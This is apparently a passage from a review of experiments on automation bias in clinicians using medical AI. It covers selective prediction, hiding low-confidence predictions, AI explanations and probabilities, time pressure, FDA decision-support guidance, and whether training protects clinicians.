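*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind such simulations with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. In an online survey, each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with intravenous diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so clinicians made three separate decisions for each case.

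The cases came from 45 real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the diagnoses. For each condition, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100 based on the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details. Jabbour and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the AI's cut-off for a diagnosis was always 50. A score of 60 for pneumonia meant that the AI had diagnosed pneumonia, not that the patient had a 60% chance of having it. No group saw the AI's diagnoses without scores, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scores. Jabbour and colleagues mention no time limit, and the median time to complete the survey was about 20 minutes.

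All the clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every AI score. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to be wrong, but still saw any other scores for the same patient. They could not continue until they confirmed that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

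Across the 45 patients, the AI made 135 predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues marked 28 of them for hiding. Only about a tenth of those 28 were right, so following the AI on them would usually have been a mistake. The main results cover only these 28 predictions.

| Outcome | No AI | Every score shown | Likely errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
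| Untreated despite needing it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosed without having the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians left 31 untreated without AI and 42 untreated when the AI deferred. Overtreatment, by contrast, returned to its original level. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

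The percentages come from separate statistical models and are not fully consistent. When the AI deferred, clinicians treated 58% of the patients who needed treatment and withheld it from 59% of those who did not, so overall accuracy should be between 58% and 59%, not 55%. The five-point recovery from 50% is therefore approximate.

Jabbour and colleagues chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and selective prediction worked almost completely on that measure. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose by seven points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The paper's full title says that false negatives increased, but the evidence for this comes from the treatment decisions.

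Diagnoses and treatments also changed in different ways. Clinicians who saw a deferral missed more conditions but diagnosed fewer that were absent, as if they had taken the message as a mild "no". They left more patients who needed treatment untreated, but treated about as many patients unnecessarily as before, which the same caution should have reduced. The confidence intervals are wide (31% to 53% for the 42% left untreated), so some of this pattern may be chance.

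### The comparison that matters to a hospital

Undertreatment rose compared with clinicians who had no AI. For a hospital that already shows every score, though, the relevant comparison is between the two AI groups. Hiding the likely errors left undertreatment almost unchanged (42% versus 41%) and lowered overtreatment from 55% to 41%. On these figures, the hospital should prefer selective prediction.

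But Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group only with the readings without AI, not with the other AI group. A comparison between the AI groups would have been stronger because the study randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the scores or deferrals, but always showed the cases without AI first. Clinicians may have answered later cases differently because they were tired or had become used to the task. A fault in the survey also showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first without the AI and then with it, but excluding the repeats did not change the results.

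The AI's other 107 predictions, which both groups saw, were right 91% of the time. For those conditions, clinicians made correct treatment decisions 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% in the selective prediction group. Weighting both sets by their number of predictions gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively.

Undertreatment on these 107 predictions fell from 15% without AI to 11% with selective prediction, but the drop was not significant. If the same share of patients needed treatment in both sets, clinicians would have missed about 18 of every 100 patients who needed treatment without AI and about 17 with selective prediction. The total would have barely changed, but a larger share of the untreated patients would have been those on whom the AI abstained. These patients tend to be difficult cases, and their doctors have the least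 help.

### Why clinicians undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Despite the check at the start, clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the condition was absent. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had scores, because people judge something to be more likely when it comes to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. The second explanation would not apply to an AI that makes only one prediction per patient. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

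Neither explanation has direct support yet. The survey did not ask clinicians what they thought a deferral meant after they had seen a few. They did rate the cases as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), so the message may have made them less sure of themselves.

The results also differed by profession and by previous use of decision support. Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and ran no significance tests on them, because the groups were too small.

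| Clinicians | Correct treatment: no AI | Correct treatment: every score | Correct treatment: likely errors hidden | Untreated: no AI | Untreated: likely errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| 78 who had used decision support | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| 181 who had not | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

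Wrong scores did more harm among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians, and hiding the scores helped them more. Undertreatment rose by about the same amount in both groups.

Previous use of decision support looks more protective. Clinicians with that experience regained all of their lost accuracy, and their undertreatment rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 among the others. However, they had undertreated more to begin with, which accounts for much of the gap between the two increases. They were also older and more likely to be physicians. The survey question covered any clinical decision support tool, so some of them may never have used AI. Hospitals have a reason to test training in what a deferral means, but this comparison does not show that such training would work.

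### Choosing what to hide without knowing the answer

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. This let them study how clinicians respond to deferrals without a poor selection method affecting the results, but no hospital could do the same. According to the paper's main text, the method hid every wrong prediction. But the appendix gives an accuracy of 91% for the predictions that stayed visible, which implies that about ten of them were wrong and that the method hid roughly 25 of the AI's 35 errors.

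A system that used its own confidence to decide which predictions to hide would probably choose less well. In the earlier invented example of 100 outputs, hiding the 20 marked 50% would remove 10 right predictions and 10 wrong ones. Clinicians would still see the four errors marked 95%, and every prediction still shown would have high confidence. Jabbour and colleagues therefore found their false negatives under favourable conditions, in which most of the errors were hidden but few of the useful predictions were.

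Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tried to choose which predictions to hide without knowing the correct answers. They trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and ran simulations on emergency department records from two American hospitals. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would need intensive care or die, and to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days.

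The clinicians were simulated. They always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took at least five medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20% of warnings about other patients and ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. Brown and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a patient who had the bad outcome would rank above one who did not. The figures below are for a realistic AI at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

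| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician shown every prediction | Clinician with predictions hidden, by type of auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Discharge | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |

Hiding predictions helped at discharge, where the clinicians did better than the AI. At triage, where they did worse, it removed most of the AI's benefit. At the other hospital, clinicians made better discharge decisions with some predictions hidden than with all of them shown, but worse ones than with no AI. The case for hiding predictions therefore depends on whether the clinicians or the AI would do better on the hidden cases.

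When a prediction was hidden, the simulated clinicians behaved as if there were no AI, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found doubtful. Brown and colleagues recognise that real users might react differently. In particular, clinicians might learn that predictions are hidden when they are likely to be wrong, and so check the ones they do see less carefully. If the AI later became less accurate because the hospital's patients had changed, an outdated auditor would fail to hide the new errors from clinicians who had stopped looking for them. Brown and colleagues call for a trial that compares showing every prediction, hiding some of them and using no AI.

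### Hiding the explanation but not the advice

A milder option is to show every recommendation but explain only those the AI is confident about. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this based on an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 patients, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then revised their answer. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Students earned more for accurate answers, and Khanna and colleagues mention no time limit.

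Half of the students saw the AI's reasoning as well as its advice. Accuracy here is the probability that a student assigned to the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% (6.3 points) when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% (4.9 points) when the advice was wrong. The abstract of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, but the draft's table has the larger figures.

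The draft also separates students by whether their first answer was right.

| First answer | Advice | Accuracy before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When students who had started out right received wrong advice, the advice itself did most of the harm. It more than halved the probability they gave to the correct drug, and the explanation lowered that probability by another 14 points. But the explanation helped a lot when students had started out wrong and received right advice.

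### Advice with and without probabilities

In the students' experiment, half saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Most studies of confidence scores don't include this comparison.

| What students saw | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
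| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When the AI gave no explanations, showing its probabilities made students less accurate when it was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was about 68% in both groups, so the probabilities shifted errors rather than reducing them. Part of this shift may come from the scoring, since a student who copied the AI's 70% and 30% would lose 30 points when the first drug was correct and gain 30 when the second was. Students with probabilities also saw a second option, which may have helped them more than the numbers did.

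Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. The difference between those two drops is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single drug.

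### Would a confidence threshold for explanations help?

Khanna and colleagues calculated that explaining only high-confidence advice would be worth $2.42 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining all advice, but they did not test their proposal on anyone. In their draft, they set the threshold at 85% confidence and assume that 45% of the advice would pass it and that 91% of that advice would be right.

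These assumptions do not seem to support the conclusion. Of 100 recommendations, 45 would come with an explanation, and about 41 of those would be right and 4 wrong. If an explanation raises accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 4.9 points when the advice is wrong, average accuracy over all 100 would rise by about 2.4 points. Explaining all 100 would raise it by about 3.3 points, because most of the advice below the threshold is also right. If explanations have the same effect at every level of confidence, they do more good than harm whenever the advice is right more than about 44% of the time, so a threshold of 85% would be far too strict.

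The proposal could still work if explanations do more harm when the AI is unsure, but an experiment would have to test that. The proposal also requires an AI whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and GPT-4o's stated confidence has done this poorly in several medical tests.

The effect of explanations varied in other experiments. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy. Practising clinicians may react less strongly than students. In a dermatology study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay users but not among experienced primary care doctors. In an earlier experiment, which AuntMinnie reported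 in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour's team gave clinicians deliberately biased predictions about respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without an explanation and 63.9% with one, a difference that was not significant.

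## Pathologists and other clinicians under time pressure

Hospital clinicians often work under time pressure, but few experiments on confidence scores impose a time limit. A hurried clinician may accept wrong advice without checking it, or decide before looking at the advice. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 pathology experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

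### Ten seconds per image

The 20 images showed breast and bowel tissue. The percentage of tumour cells matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few of them, which may lead to the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25%, the share that direct DNA sequencing needs. They counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

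Each expert completed one round alone and then one with AI, assessing ten images against a countdown and ten without one in each round. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. The screen showed its estimate, the cells it had detected and some typical examples, but no confidence score. The experiment therefore tests how time pressure affects reliance on AI, but not how it affects the use of confidence scores.

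| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgments | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

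Wrong advice overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the time limit. Across both conditions, it overturned 38 correct judgments, while right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. Average error still fell, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the cut-off. If the true figure is 24%, an expert who goes from 10% to 26% is much more accurate but is now on the wrong side of 25%.

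When wrong advice overturned a judgment, the result was on average 8.4 points further from the truth under the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though they had too few cases for a significance test. The standard deviation of the errors was 17 points without the limit and 21 with it. Treating the 38 cases as independent gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between the averages, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

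### Whether the experts leaned on the AI more

The weights in the table come from a model of how the experts reached their AI-aided estimates:

final estimate = constant + p × own first estimate + q × AI's estimate

An AI estimate 10 points higher raised the expert's final estimate by 4.1 points without the time limit (weight q = 0.41) and by 4.8 points with it (q = 0.48). Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two conditions separately and did not test whether the weights differed. However, their index of reliance, a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, rose significantly under the time limit, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

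*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same increase, from 0.49 to 0.55, in the same number of assessments. It probably describes the same experiment, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It also reports that the experts' average confidence in their AI-aided estimates barely fell, from 3.65 out of 5 without the ten-second limit to 3.63 with it.

The increase in reliance may partly reflect rushed first estimates. The time limit also applied in the first round, where it made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate. A rushed first estimate would predict the final estimate less well, so the statistical model could give more weight to the AI's estimate.

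The index has a similar weakness because it counts movement in any direction. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert then estimates 10%. The expert has moved away from the advice, but the index is 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, as if the expert had moved partway toward it. More erratic estimates could raise the index without any extra reliance. To rule this out, researchers would need a group that estimated twice under the time limit without AI.

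Even if the experts relied more on the AI when rushed, this was not clearly harmful. The time limit raised their average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI, although the difference between those effects was not statistically significant. The countdown also imitates a busy laboratory imperfectly, because the pressure there comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

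### Why other studies disagree about time pressure

Many accounts of automation bias assume that time pressure makes it worse. The usual reasoning is that people in a hurry have less attention to spare for checking. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes over-reliance as a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload.

Experimental results are less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. They also cite a study of consumers' price judgments, in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees.

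*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports one clear effect and one unclear effect from the same task. Lay people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a reason for each recommendation but apparently no confidence score. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people agreed with, so the measure includes mistakes people might have made without the AI.

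In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the advice before answering, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. People who had worked with timers kept working faster after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned 316 people to work either with timers throughout or without them.

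| What people saw | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| Advice before answering | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

Time pressure increased over-reliance on advice that came first (p = 0.008), but it also made that advice more useful. The advice raised accuracy by 11 percentage points without timers and by 23 points with them, because people working alone did much worse in a hurry.

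Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. In another experiment, people saw the AI's prediction at the start and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Hurry may make people stick with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The pathology result fits this pattern, since the AI's estimate was already on the screen when the experts began their second assessment.

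### Trauma clinicians with a countdown and a risk score

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined a time limit with a displayed risk. In the study, 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers from six American health systems had to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each of the 12 cases was based on real patients and presented as a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half. Participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after the report ended, with a countdown on the screen. The main analysis included 34 participants because one had technical problems.

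In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the important findings as the report went on. In the remaining six, once the report had ended, the same display also gave a recommendation on each treatment and the patient's predicted risk of needing it. Each participant received 12 recommendations, of which nine were right and three were wrong. The wrong ones all concerned treatments for which the predicted risk was borderline, so the risk offered a clue about which recommendations to doubt.

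Clinicians made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI and about two thirds of the time when shown the recommendations and risks. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with this display as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Showing only the collected findings did not significantly improve decisions, but the difference between the two displays was not significant either.

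Some of the improvement is hard to attribute to the recommendations. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet among final answers chosen before then, 64% were right in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with findings alone. The 64% excludes wrong answers that participants later corrected, which raises it slightly. Chance or easier cases may explain some of the remaining difference.

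In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation (134 of 408), participants had already answered and moved on before it appeared. When it appeared in time, they rarely changed their minds.

| Answer before the recommendation | Recommendation | Participants who switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 |

These clinicians under-relied on the AI far more than they over-relied on it, as in the simulations by Cabitza and colleagues. Wrong advice may have been more persuasive when it came before a decision. In 12 cases, participants had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and in six of those cases they then answered wrongly. Twelve cases are too few to conclude much from, and some of the six answers might have been wrong anyway.

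The experiment cannot show whether the risk figures helped, because every participant who saw a recommendation also saw the risk. Everyone also worked under the time limit. To learn whether clinicians use scores differently in a hurry, researchers would have to compare advice with and without scores, each with and without a time limit.

While designing the display, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians. Fifteen wanted to see the patient's probability of receiving the treatment, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. In interviews, some doctors found risk levels hard to interpret without an explicit recommendation. One said that "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?", which a doctor with 30 seconds to decide has little time to work out.

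### Whether uncertainty displays save time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes using AI confidence to divide a fixed amount of time between cases. Under its assumptions, people should get as much time as possible when the AI's confidence is low and as little as possible when it is high. For example, someone with 200 seconds for ten cases could spend 10 seconds on each of eight high-confidence cases and 60 seconds on each of two low-confidence ones, instead of 20 seconds on every case.

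The rule gives people more time to move away from a doubtful prediction, but the least time to catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

Clinicians slowed down over low-confidence images in the breast ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues. But *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that showing uncertainty saved time on average. The study's AI outlines infected areas on spinal MRI scans. It processes each scan many times with random parts of the network switched off, and a coloured map marks where the results are uncertain.

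The map gave information about where the AI was wrong. On scans from two hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AI misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest.

Nine doctors, three at each of three levels of seniority, then reviewed the AI's outlines for 30 patients. Each doctor saw the outline with the uncertainty map for 15 patients and the outline alone for the other 15, so this study did compare the same kind of AI output with and without uncertainty information. Duan and colleagues mention no time limit.

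| Outcome | Outline alone | Outline with uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Perceived quality of the outline, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The map cut review time by 6.6 seconds, or about 15% (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 12.1 seconds). The doctors may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas. They may also have stopped checking the areas the map left unmarked, which would make omission errors more likely. The average time is consistent with both explanations, and Duan and colleagues do not report separate times for good and bad outlines.

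The study also did not measure whether the doctors noticed the AI's errors. The reported "alert accuracy" of 80% means that the map marked the faulty area in four of the five cases where the AI had clearly failed. The doctors rated the outlines but apparently did not have to correct them.

The rise in average trust does not show whether the map helped the doctors judge the AI correctly. Duan and colleagues chose ten patients with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. If the map had helped, trust should have risen for the good outlines and fallen for the poor ones. The published averages combine all three groups, so they are consistent with either that pattern or a general rise that included the poor outlines. The doctors also rated the outlines as better when they could see the map, although the outlines were the same.

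Duan and colleagues suggest that low-uncertainty cases could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, while high-uncertainty cases would need a senior doctor's review. At their chosen threshold, about one in ten low-uncertainty cases would still have an unreliable outline. This estimate comes from only 50 patients and has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 27%. A doctor who trusted the low-uncertainty label would have little reason to look for those errors.

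### What American guidance says about urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assumes that urgency worsens automation bias. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law.

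Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. Software that analyses medical images fails one of them, so AI for pathology slides, mammograms or MRI scans is a device however much time the clinician has. Another criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this last criterion because the clinician probably won't have enough time for such a review. In its guidance, the FDA describes both commission and omission errors and states that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. Failing the criterion means that the software remains a device under FDA oversight, not that AI is banned from emergencies.

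One of the examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary medical information. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but software that predicts the same risk over the next 24 hours remains a focus of its oversight. The display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested would probably be a device for the same reason.

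The rule seems reasonable even though the evidence on automation bias is mixed. The trauma clinicians seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation, but they had little time to review the basis for any recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for citing only one source, from 2004, for its account of automation bias.

To help software meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind it and its performance in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the output flag problems with the individual patient's information, such as missing or unexpected values. Its recommendations do not include confidence scores. Warnings about a patient's information could show a clinician why to doubt the software's recommendation, which a percentage alone does not, but they take time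 to read.

The 2026 guidance moved the discussion of urgent decisions from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. Covington, another law firm, finds in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the overall approach is largely unchanged and the meaning of "time-critical" is still unclear. The guidance mainly addresses decisions rushed because the patient is getting worse, rather than because many other patients are waiting.

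## Whether training and experience protect clinicians

Training in AI, such as a course on how language models fail, might teach clinicians to resist wrong advice. Clinicians might also know enough medicine to recognise wrong advice without that training. Researchers use the word "trained" for both, so readers can easily mistake evidence about medical experience for evidence about AI training.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

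*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required only ten hours of training or more, including hands-on practice.

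The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of the six recommendations, intending the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. They mention no confidence scores.

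Three physicians scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second measure was how often the participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
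|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those participants, the gap among them was about 40 points. Both assumptions are rough, since a physician who catches one error may start to doubt the sound recommendations too.

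The gap may also overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because the control group had correct advice on the three cases that differed, and that advice probably helped. Nobody diagnosed the cases without access to the recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from that help.

### Why the trial does not test the course

Qazi and colleagues showed that automation bias can remain after 20 hours of training. They could not measure how much of it the training had removed, because every participant had taken the course. That would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. The effect of training on the bias would then be:

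reduction in bias = (U₁ − U₂) − (T₁ − T₂)

- U₁ and U₂ are the untrained physicians' average scores with sound and flawed advice.
- T₁ and T₂ are the trained physicians' average scores with sound and flawed advice.

The trial measured the loss only among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course removed almost half of the bias. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 10, it made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by making them comfortable with the tool. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, has the same limitation because all of its participants were trained in AI.

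A teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students also lacked an untrained group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave the students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change had helped.

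### Teaching clinicians when to trust an AI

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared two groups of ten general physicians at a Japanese medical university, but the researchers did not assign participants at random. The group that did an exercise in judging when to trust a diagnostic AI diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the group that did not. The 95% confidence interval for the exercise's effect runs from a benefit of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a large improvement is unlikely.

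The physicians who did the exercise judged the AI's trustworthiness correctly in 61.5% of their 200 answers. When they judged it correctly, they also made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Better judgment of the AI may not have caused the better diagnoses, because a physician who already knows what is wrong with the patient can easily see whether the AI is right.

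A much shorter lesson had a more encouraging result but taught a different skill. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, nine radiology residents in Munich suggested up to three diagnoses for difficult brain MRI scans. They first used ordinary internet search, then a search engine based on a language model, and finally the same engine after a tutorial of at most ten minutes.

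| Stage | Correct diagnosis among the three | High or very high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 32.2% | 18% |
| Language model, before tutorial | 44.8% | 31% |
| Language model, after tutorial | 62.5% | 54% |

The tutorial taught residents to describe the image in detail and give the model relevant medical history, but included no practice in spotting errors. Each set of scans appeared equally often at each stage, so differences in difficulty between the sets do not explain the improvement. Practice may explain some of it, because every resident went through the stages in the same order and had already worked through 20 cases by the last one, ten of them with the language model. No group used the model a second time without the tutorial for comparison. The model made false statements about as often after the tutorial (5.7% of queries) as before it (4.6%). The residents became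 more accurate and more confident, but Kim and colleagues do not report whether they also became better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

### Practice with feedback

Before the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists looked through 50 example cases with the AI's probabilities, apparently without learning the right answers. Feedback might have made that practice more useful. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* tested feedback in a randomised experiment in the Netherlands, although without AI. In it, 125 medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also learned why. All three groups then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback.

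The researchers used R², which ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how closely the interns' confidence tracked their accuracy. It was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with feedback on accuracy, and 0.19 with both feedback and an explanation. These correspond to correlations of about 0.22, 0.35 and 0.44, so confidence was only moderately related to accuracy even in the best group. A high R² would not guarantee good calibration, because an intern whose confidence was always 20 points too high could still have one.

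The interns took the final test immediately after the practice, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last a week. It also does not show that interns who judge their own accuracy better would use an AI better. Martin's analysis of the chest X-ray data suggested such a link, but a fragile one.

Experiments that gave people feedback on an AI's mistakes have mostly used non-clinicians. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), crowdworkers answered selected examples and then saw how they and the AI had done. The researchers chose the examples using a model of how people generalise, which assumes that someone who sees the AI fail on one case will expect it to fail on similar cases, and will otherwise rely on their earlier opinion of it. About half of the participants worked out where the AI tended to be wrong, and they performed better afterwards.

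*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that this kind of introduction raised accuracy by 5.4% on one task but not on a set of multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. With the AI's help, people answered about 75% correctly, slightly more than the AI did, whether or not they had the introduction.

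Feedback on errors can also lower trust too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. That would turn over-reliance into under-reliance, as happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence scores were too high.

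### A warning instead of a course

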